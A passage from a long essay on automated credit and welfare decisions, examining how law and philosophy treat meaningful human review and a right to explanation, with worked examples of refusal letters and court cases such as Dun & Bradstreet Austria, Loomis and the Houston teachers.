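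The consultation draft of March 2025 asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they have information it lacks, how many cases they assess each day and how often they overrule the algorithm. It sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It also describes errors that a person should be able to catch easily. For example, a misplaced comma can make a payment look large enough to suggest fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected.

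Formal authority to overrule an algorithm is not enough if reviewers are afraid to use it. When Polish job centres introduced an algorithm that classified unemployed people, staff rarely overruled it. The staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct the classifications because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

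Records of overturned decisions are among the best evidence regulators have, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that EU institutions record and analyse every override. But the Dutch draft accepts that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning an algorithm. A bank could reduce this problem by checking confirmed refusals as closely as overturned ones, so that its officer cannot avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the model.

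The EDPS checklist also recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, regular tests with planted errors, and the power to halt the whole system without reprisals. Several of these recommendations fit the evidence on attention, such as the finding that people notice failures better when monitoring is their only task. However, the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and meeting every item on it does not show that an institution complies with the law.

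The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to compensate for a bad system. If people must intervene often to prevent harm, the institution should fix the system before using it. A high rate of overturned decisions can therefore be a sign of careful reviewers, a poor model or both.

### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies even when a decision is not fully automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee press "confirm".

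Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and interrupt the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

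The AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but awareness is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight.

Banks also have more time to prepare, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

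### Moving the reviewer to after the decision

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts in statute the condition that EU regulators put in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not set a minimum review time or rate of overturned decisions, so organisations have to look to the UK regulator's 2026 guidance.

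The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, a UK bank no longer has to rely on one of the three exceptions. It can use the model to refuse the applicant if the bank tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

This could give reviewers more time. Suppose the model refuses 400 people a day and 5% of them object, the share that Cigna expected to appeal its refusals. The officer then has 20 files and 24 minutes for each. But if 8 of the 400 refusals are mistaken and those applicants are no more likely to object than the others, he will see on average

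$$8\times 0.05=0.4$$

mistaken refusals a day. The other 7.6 stand, however carefully he works. People also have to know that they can object. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in.

The EU may move in the same direction. A bank that relies on the contract exception now has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could make the decision instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an organisation should not be barred from fully automating a decision just because a person could make it. Applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment and was not yet law in August 2026. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have differed under the new text,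 although Uber would still have had to provide the safeguards.

American states are adopting similar rights. Colorado's SB 26-189, a 2026 law that replaces the state's earlier AI Act, includes a right to human review after certain adverse decisions. It is due to take effect in January 2027. California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions, and the duties they impose also start in January 2027. These duties apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under California's rules, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

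California has one of the clearest definitions of human review, and our officer would not meet it if he looked only at the score. The definition may not help a loan applicant much, though, because the state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers.

### What a regulator can check

These rules ask for much the same things from a reviewer, but some are far easier to verify than others:

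| Condition | Evidence a bank can produce | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A written power to overrule the model, and cases in which the officer used it | Whether he fears the consequences of using it |
| Time | Files per shift and seconds per file | Whether he spends the time reading the file |
| Influence on outcomes | The share of outputs he overturns | Whether he overturns the right ones |
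| Understanding | Training records and test results | Whether he recognises a wrong output in a real file |

Regulators can use records of a reviewer's authority and time to identify a sham review, but not to establish that a review is good. An officer who has no "overturn" button, or only 1.2 seconds per file, is not reviewing anything, and a regulator can recognize this without a theory of explanation.

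The share of outputs that a reviewer overturns can be especially misleading. Suppose two officers each review 400 files, 8 of which have wrong outputs, and each officer overturns 8 outputs. One corrects 6 of the errors and makes 2 new ones, while the other misses every error and makes 8 new ones. Both have an overturn rate of 2%, which is exactly the model's error rate, so a regulator might mistake either officer for a perfect reviewer.

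The rules take understanding for granted more often than any other condition. The Dutch draft suggests asking reviewers how the output would change if an input changed, and whether they know how often the algorithm is wrong. These questions are useful, but the apartment-price experiment showed that people can predict a model's output well and still be worse at correcting its mistakes.

Planted errors test more directly whether a reviewer can do the job. The Dutch draft describes "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds in misleading data or outputs and sees whether reviewers object. Learning much about one person takes a fair number of these tests. If an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, his true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If he catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The bank must also count how many sound outputs he overturns, since an officer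 who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

Regulators recommend such tests, but neither Article 22 nor Article 14 expressly requires them. The bank still has a reason to run them, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This duty became an issue for the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, when the data protection regulator examined the software the tax authority used to select people for checks. The regulator was concerned, among other things, that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet prove that it did.

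## What the law requires to be explained

A bank can prove to a regulator that its officer reviews refusals properly without telling the refused applicants anything. Legal scholars disagreed from 2017 about whether the GDPR also entitles applicants to an explanation, and the EU's highest court did not answer that question until 2025.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. Article 22, which is binding on organisations, does not list an explanation among its safeguards.

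In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of individual automated decisions. An earlier draft had included one, and they thought legislators had dropped it on purpose. Articles 13 to 15 still require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time an organisation collects someone's data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Article 15 lets people ask later but uses the same words, so they gave it the same meaning. On their reading, a bank must tell a credit applicant that its model considers income and arrears, but not why it gave her a score of 0.20.

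Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that the information must be meaningful to the affected person, who usually has no technical training, and must at least let her use her other rights. They also doubted that explaining a system differs much from explaining one of its decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who understands it and knows the inputs can work out why the applicant got 0.20.

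That is true of SCHUFA's published table of points, but less true of a sentence in a privacy notice such as "we consider your income and payment history", which applies to every applicant, whether the bank accepted or refused them.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely vindicated Selbst and Powles. A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

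An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, and a second court, in Vienna, had to work out what the agency still owed her. The Vienna court's expert proposed a long list:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

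The EU judges instead held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the agency had used. The judges called this a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. They used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, and reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it.

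A formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. But a company must explain even a complex model. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017.

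The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable score it sent CK and the assessment behind the refusal. However, they did not adopt the expert's list, which included the scores that would have let CK check the explanation. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information if nobody could verify it. CK now has a right to a true explanation, but she depends largely on a regulator or a court to check whether she has received one.

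The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret can no longer decide alone what to withhold. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, because national law cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. But the case, which concerned an explanation about a phone contract, took more than five years to get from the first Austrian ruling to this one.

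### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a 31-page draft on how to meet this duty. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) and PPC Land (2026) describe two kinds of explanation:

| | General explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Always available, usually before the decision | When the affected person asks, in principle within a month |
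| Data | The categories of personal data the organisation may use | The data that counted in her case |
| Method | The overall weight of each factor | The weight of each factor in her case, and steps such as intermediate scores |
| Outcome | How the organisation reaches decisions in general | How her data led to her result |

The authority recommends giving people a short overview first and letting them click through to the details. It also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. An organisation may withhold information to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but only if it can point to a concrete risk. It must still explain as much as it can and tell the person that it has left something out and why.

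The draft places models on a range from readable to opaque. Small decision trees, simple sums and systems with a few rules are at the readable end. The authority gives the example of a model that predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. The authority's test for readability is almost the same as Selbst and Barocas's test of whether a person can predict a model's output in their head.

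Larger rule systems and some neural networks fall in the middle, where SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can help, though the authority doubts that they help enough. According to PPC Land, it relies on an interdisciplinary study which found that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough to give the affected person control over it. The authority thinks no sufficient technique exists for the most opaque models. Before using such a model, an organisation must therefore establish whether it can explain the decisions at all.

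If the bank cannot explain a model's loan refusals, it should not let that model refuse loans by itself. Rudin's proposed ban would allow a black box that outperformed every interpretable model, but under the Dutch draft the bank would still need an explanation, even if its model performed better.

The authority is stricter about counterfactuals than the EU judges seem to be, although the two views are compatible. A bank that reruns its model with a higher income learns something about how the model behaves. But it may still have to tell the applicant which of her other data the model used, which a single counterfactual doesn't show.

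The draft also rejects a language model's account of itself as a valid explanation, on the ground that the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. If someone asks for the square root of 9 and the model answers 3 because 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it produced it. When Anthropic traced how Claude does arithmetic, it found that some of Claude's accounts of its own method were true and others were false. A bank cannot tell which accounts are true without a separate test, and it could then give the applicant the test result instead.

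The authority said at a privacy conference in May that it would publish the guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. It had apparently not published a final version by early October.

The Dutch privacy authority is already asking companies for explanations. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports on the authority's study of 29 Dutch debt collection agencies. Agencies use AI to gather information about debtors, including their social media activity, and then estimate the chance of getting paid. The authority found that some decisions were fully automated, and it wants agencies to tell debtors clearly how they use algorithms. The trade association supports the recommendations but could not say whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

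### Decisions that a person helped to make

The right that CK won applies to solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA judgment include scores that a lender relies on heavily. If our loan officer reads the file and decides for himself, the bank can argue that it must give the applicant a copy of her data but need not explain the model's logic. If that argument succeeds, a proper human review would leave her with less explanation than a sham review. Article 15 requires the explanation "at least" for automated decisions, so a wider duty is possible, but the judges did not have to decide whether there is one.

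Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already give her such a right.

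The bank would then have to explain how its officer reached his decision as well as how its model produced the score. It can test the model by rerunning it without the arrears, but it can't test the officer that way, and the experiments on stockings and swapped photographs suggest that he may not know how much the score of 0.20 influenced him. If he wrote down his own view before he saw the score, the bank could at least show whether the score changed it.

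It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry gave the date as 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). The amendment of July 2026 then postponed the duties for credit scoring and similar high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so the original date may still hold. But if an applicant relies on Article 86 before December 2027, a bank could argue that a right concerning high-risk systems has no practical effect until the rules on those systems apply.

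The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states are due to apply from 20 November 2026, may help borrowers sooner. It entitles consumers to an explanation and a review by a person whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a bank employee also takes part in the assessment.

### American credit notices

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant its specific reasons, whether they come from a model, a loan officer or both.

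Regulation B requires the lender to state its principal reasons, and the official commentary adds that these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In 2023 the CFPB warned lenders using AI not to simply tick the closest reason on the sample form. That warning may no longer be current guidance, but the regulation's appendix contains the same rule.

The commentary even describes how to find the main reasons in a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each feature with the average of those who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants, and reports the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers:

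| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 50 | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |

The applicant's income is the main reason for her denial and her missed payments rank last when she is compared with applicants who barely passed, but her missed payments rank first when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that gives two reasons could use the first comparison and leave out the missed payments, and a notice based on either comparison would be lawful. SHAP has the same problem because the contributions it calculates also depend on the comparison group.

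A black box does not assign points to individual features, so the lender cannot apply either method directly. The commentary accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but a black box has no official results to compare them with.

These notices also contain less than the Dutch authority wants. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of employment" without saying that it was too short. It also does not have to tell her what would have changed the result, and the Act gives her no right to have a person review the decision. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law lets her get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it.

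### Secret scores in American courts

No general American law entitles people to an explanation of other automated decisions. When a government agency uses a secret score, people have relied on their constitutional right to due process, but that right does not apply to a private bank's decisions. Courts reached different results in two well-known due process cases.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, that rated him a high risk. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighed its factors. The state's supreme court let the sentence stand because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the report, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to warn judges that the method is secret,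 that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that studies have questioned how the tool treats minority offenders.

The right to check the inputs is useful because a form with 130 entries will often contain a mistake. But without the weights, Loomis could not tell whether a particular mistake mattered. The trial judge also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Nobody can test that claim, and judges are no better than other people at knowing what influenced them.

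In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were right. The school district rated teachers with software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and it wanted to remove most of those with low ratings. The software company kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the ratings from the information available. The district had also admitted that it could not promptly correct one teacher's rating, since rerunning the analysis might change everyone else's. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they could not verify.

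The judge did not think the company would have to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, it should stop using it for such decisions. The Dutch authority reaches much the same conclusion about opaque models.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because in Houston a teacher could lose her job because of her score alone, whereas in Wisconsin the score was officially one consideration among several. The weakness of *Loomis* is that the court relied on the judge's own account of how much the score counted. The Houston ruling is the better guide to what a person needs to contest a score, but it came from a trial court and does not bind other courts.

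### South Africa's automated grant checks

A simple, true explanation can still leave a bad decision in place. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020 for people with no income, pays 370 rand (about $23) a month. Rules adopted in 2022 made applications online-only and, in many cases, made the results of automated checks final. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how the system searched applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. It counted any deposit as income, even a loan or money received on behalf of someone else, and the databases were outdated and full of errors.

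The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of those who lost the grant may have had an income, so the fall doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. But the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the group it meant to help.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote.

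The grant system refused a woman because 500 rand entered her account in May. It could easily have given her this reason, and she would have understood it at once. But to get the grant, she also needed someone who could accept that her sister had lent her the money, and appeals were online-only too.

### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose that the bank's model refuses our applicant without any review. This invented letter would fail the European standards:

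> Your application was unsuccessful. Our system gave you a FIN-RISK value of 0.20. Your income, payment history and overall risk profile may have affected this result.

The bank does not tell her which data it used or what the value means. Because the letter says "may" and "could", she cannot tell whether any of these factors mattered. An American lender could not legally send this letter either, because it gives no specific reason.

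This one might pass:

> We have refused your application for a loan of £8,000. A computer model made this decision, and no employee reviewed your file. The model estimates how likely you are to repay, on a scale from 0 to 1. You scored 0.20, and we lend at 0.50 or above. The model used two facts about you: the income of £30,000 that you gave us, and a phone bill of £85 that a credit agency reported as unpaid in March. The unpaid bill lowered your score most. We ran the model again without it and you scored 0.55, so we would have lent to you. We would also have lent to you with the unpaid bill and an income of £45,000. If either fact is wrong, or you think we have judged your application unfairly, you can send us evidence, and an employee who can change the decision will read it. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

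The second letter is useful if the bank has made a mistake about her. If she paid the bill in February, she can send the receipt, and she knows from the rerun that the correction is enough to get her the loan. If she withheld payment because the phone company had overcharged her, she can argue that the unpaid bill is weak evidence of whether she repays her debts. That argument helps only if the employee can act on it, which was not the case in South Africa.

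She also needs to see the same facts as the bank. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes this problem in online tests for job applicants, where the employer sometimes sees more detailed results than the candidate. The authority considers it hard, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they cannot see.

The letter is much less useful if she wants to challenge the model. It gives no evidence that people with an unpaid £85 bill are more likely to default, and she cannot tell from her own case how the bank treats other groups. A counterfactual can sometimes expose discrimination. PPC Land mentions a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically refused him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. But a letter like hers would not reveal discrimination if the model used features that stand in for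 sex or language.

An honest explanation would also be harder to write if a language model had been given her whole file. The bank could not truthfully claim that the model used only two facts, because it had also received her letters, statements and the remark in the margin. Removing the unpaid bill and running the model again would show that the bill mattered, but not whether anything else did.

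## What is owed to the person affected

In the second letter, the bank told the applicant which facts the model used and what would have changed the result. Suppose she would have defaulted, so the refusal was correct. According to premise 4, the bank would still have wronged her if it had sent only the word "refused", because a decision-maker who gives no faithful explanation wrongs the person affected. European law now entitles people to an explanation of some decisions, but philosophers disagree about whether they also have a moral claim to one.

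### Planning and objecting

One argument for a right to explanation comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and finally execute without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, and he can't show that he kept them. Vredenburgh calls what he lacks *informed self-advocacy*. It includes having a say in what the rules are, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected. Her argument has five steps:

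1. People have a right if it protects an important, widespread interest that is under threat, if it protects that interest better than the alternatives, and if nobody could reasonably reject its cost.
2. Informed self-advocacy is an important interest wherever an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. Such power is fair and legitimate only if they can follow the rules and correct mistakes.
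3. Complicated bureaucracies and black boxes threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Organisations can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Vredenburgh defends the fourth step with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, needed only a single piece of evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that they would not have seen what was wrong unless the employer had told them why the test was supposed to matter for the job.

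That is plausible, but the case supports free legal help at least as well as it supports a right to explanation. Vredenburgh asks for both, and wants people to have free expert help much as welfare claimants have caseworkers who can tell them which form they forgot to sign. An expert who hears from many rejected applicants can also notice a pattern that none of them could see from a single refusal.

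The explanations she wants are not the kind that LIME or SHAP produce. An organisation should state the rule it applied and its main reasons for having that rule, so that people can object. It should also tell them what generally leads to the result they want, so that they can plan. She does not usually ask for the motivating reasons behind a single decision. Our bank could satisfy much of this by adding a few lines to its letter, here with invented figures:

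> We consider unpaid bills because they help us predict who will fall behind on a loan. Among our past borrowers, 14 in 100 of those with an unpaid bill fell behind, compared with 4 in 100 of those without one.

The applicant now has some evidence that the bill matters. If she disputed hers, she can ask whether the 14 in 100 included people who also disputed theirs.

Sometimes people need to know only the general rule behind a decision. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, when she earned nothing. The program would assume she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported no income. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people did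 not need an explanation of their own case to see why their debt notices were wrong.

The fifth step is the weakest. To keep costs down, Vredenburgh would let an organisation make decisions with a complex model and explain them with simpler rules that roughly match it. But where the rules and the model disagree, someone can spend a year meeting the published rules and still get a refusal. She accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and that simple explanations can create an illusion of understanding. Where a decision imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out a black box that leaves them no way to learn how to comply, but she would tolerate rougher explanations where people compete for a benefit. A bank could avoid the problem by promising to follow the simple rules it publishes.

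Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a general right to an explanation. They argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to get, or not the best way to achieve what we want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

The rarity of mistakes matters less when explanations are easy to produce. Suppose one refusal in a hundred rests on a mistake that only the applicant would recognise, such as a bill she has already paid. The bank doesn't know which refusal it is, so it has to explain all hundred to catch it. That seems reasonable if software can fill in the letters, but it might not be if every explanation took an engineer a day.

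### A duty to consider her case

Vredenburgh's argument is about what the applicant can do after a decision. The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl are concerned with how the decider reached it. They defend the Explainability Thesis, which is that people who make decisions about others are often obliged not to rest those decisions on black boxes. Their reasoning can be laid out like this:

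1. Someone who makes a serious decision about another person owes her proper consideration.
2. This means taking care to get the relevant facts right, and letting those facts settle the decision.
3. Someone who rests a decision on a black box often cannot tell which facts settled it.
4. He therefore often fails to give her the consideration he owes her.

On this view, the bank may wrong the applicant even if she never asks for an explanation, and a good letter afterwards does not put it right. The officer who presses "confirm" because 0.20 is less than 0.50 is also at fault on this view, since he has not considered her at all.

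One difficulty for the thesis is that doctors rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they don't understand, and nobody thinks they neglect their patients by doing so. The best reply is that a blood test establishes one fact, which the doctor weighs with others, whereas the score of 0.20 is already the result of such weighing. The thesis is therefore more convincing against black boxes that settle a decision than against those that contribute one piece of evidence.

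The third step also applies to people. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs suggest that few people would ever give proper consideration if it required knowing exactly what influenced their decisions. The officer's duty has to be something he can fulfil, such as reading the file and weighing the relevant facts before he sees the score.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard that critics set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. They had good evidence that these drugs worked, and patients benefited. London concludes that where we understand little about the underlying causes, preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients by leading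 doctors to miss diseases or order unnecessary tests.

Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this to defend unexplained AI for at least lower-risk health uses, provided it passes rigorous testing. He is replying to Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that people with power over our vital interests must give reasons we could accept. Maclure admits that individual doctors and judges are opaque, but points out that institutions make up for this through hearings, reviews and appeals. She thinks nothing comparable exists for black boxes.

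Da Silva answers that much of it does exist. Before a medical tool reaches a patient, it may have to pass ethics review, clinical trials, a regulator's assessment of safety and effectiveness, and a decision about public funding. The doctor who uses it must then follow professional standards. At each stage somebody has to give reasons for allowing the tool, and those reasons don't depend on knowing how it works. He admits that not every tool goes through every stage and that regulators often accept weak evidence, but he would raise the standard of evidence rather than demand explanations. He also thinks doctors should probably tell patients when nobody understands how a tool works.

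Da Silva imagines a tool that has done well for years on varied groups of patients, including groups unlike those in its training data. A SHAP analysis then gives a bizarre account of which inputs matter. He would investigate but keep the tool on the market, which is sensible given its record on unfamiliar patients. The classifier that sorted posts by a word in the message header also had high accuracy, but only on material from the same source as its training data, so a strange explanation was a good reason to distrust it.

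His case is weaker for rationing. He argues that unexplained AI can meet a widely used standard that requires a health service to publish relevant reasons for its decisions and let people appeal. A patient whom a black box has placed low in a queue can appeal, but it is hard to see what grounds she could give.

### Justification without motives

Babic and colleagues accept that black boxes can make such decisions, but they would give the patient a justification instead of an explanation. They illustrate the difference with John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the service will test it and tell him the result, which is easier than seeing his doctor. This motivating reason explains his donation but does not justify it, because he puts other people at risk when he could have a test at the doctor's.

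Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are supposed to provide something like the model's motivating reasons but fail to do so. Organisations can still give normative reasons, the considerations that make a decision right. Similarly, an appeal court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not usually try to discover what motivated him, although proof of a bribe would be an exception. Babic and colleagues conclude that we can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and people can justify what it does.

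Justifying a decision to the person it affects is demanding. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney, placing 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young, healthy Black patients. A Black patient called Tom is 57th. To justify his place, somebody would have to argue from his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he could expect to gain, while respecting limits such as never counting his race. It is hard to imagine how that argument could succeed. Babic and colleagues do not want software to write these justifications, and they would not require one for every output. They think decisions about scarce medical care need one and high-speed share trading does not. In cases between these, they think people could apply for one.

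Scott Robbins proposed in 2019 that we should demand an explanation of the decision, not of the person or machine that made it. But he added that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that we may know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight each should get. For example, a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, and use a model to find the best way to combine them.

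Their proposal has a gap when a model is reliable but not perfect. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 refusals are mistaken. "Our model is accurate, and it considers only your finances" justifies the bank's practice equally well to all 100 people, but it doesn't help the ten show that their own refusals are wrong. To help them, someone would have to argue from the facts of each case, as with Tom, which would mean a person was deciding the case again.

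Human review of a black-box decision is only partly like an appeal in court. Appeal judges can examine the reasons the trial judge gave for the ruling and has to stand by. An employee who invents reasons for a model's output afterwards can probably find them as easily for a mistaken refusal as for a sound one.

### The red sports car

Babic and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough for trust. They describe a simple, open algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand the algorithm, and understanding it makes them trust it less.

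They are right, but few defenders of explanation claim otherwise. Vredenburgh would ask for the reason behind the rule, and there isn't one. Grant, Behrends and Basl could object that an irrelevant fact partly determined the decision.

The example is more interesting if we hide the rule inside a black box. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Suppose half of all patients get an organ, so that the rule lowers an owner's chance from 50% to 45%. If there are 20 owners on the list, it costs them one organ between them, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference, an auditor would need the records of about

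$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.50\times0.50}+0.84\sqrt{0.45\times0.55}\right)^2}{(0.50-0.45)^2}\approx 780$$

owners. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. Testing the model directly is far easier. If the auditor runs one patient's file twice, with and without the car, the difference appears immediately. Judging by outcomes alone would therefore miss an arbitrary rule that affects few people, although a simple question about the model would expose it.

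### The Finnish loan applicant

In 2015 a Finnish man applied for credit to buy building materials online. The lender refused him because of his sex and first language, though he had no record of missed payments. Its system also scored people by age and place of residence. In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened the lender with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

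The lender could have defended its system as accurate, since it rested on statistics about who repays. It could also have told him, truthfully and respectably, "We lend to people who are likely to repay, and our records suggest that you are less likely to." That justification would have given him no reason to suspect discrimination. Babic and colleagues would surely condemn the use of sex and language, but nobody can condemn it without knowing about it. He needed a faithful explanation, which would have told him what had in fact produced the refusal.

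An audit might also have found the problem. Some philosophers argue that records of outcomes are enough to detect bias, and such records could have shown that the lender refused men more often than women, but not whether the reason was sex itself or the men's lower incomes. The lender also understood its scoring system and could describe it in a sentence, so the case is good evidence against secrecy but tells us less about what someone is owed when the lender itself cannot explain the model.

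### The cancer model

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models for detecting an early cancer. Of every 100 people who have it, a model that nobody can explain finds 90 and the best interpretable model finds 80. If the hospital insists on an explanation, it misses ten more of every 100 cancers. By Vredenburgh's own test, a right exists only if nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes, and those ten patients could reasonably reject this one.

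Patients would also lose little without an explanation of the model's result. A patient cannot plan her life to pass a scan, and the hospital is not applying a rule she could have obeyed. She needs to know how often the model is wrong for people like her, that nobody understands how it works, and what will happen next. If a biopsy follows, it can show whether the model was right about her.

A loan applicant lacks the advantages a patient has. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but no test can show that a refused applicant would have repaid. The doctor and the patient both want the right diagnosis, whereas the bank loses little by refusing a good customer. London's comparison with aspirin also depends on a trial that measured how patients fared. A lender that uses this comparison to defend a black box should first have tested its refusals by lending to some of the applicants it would have refused.

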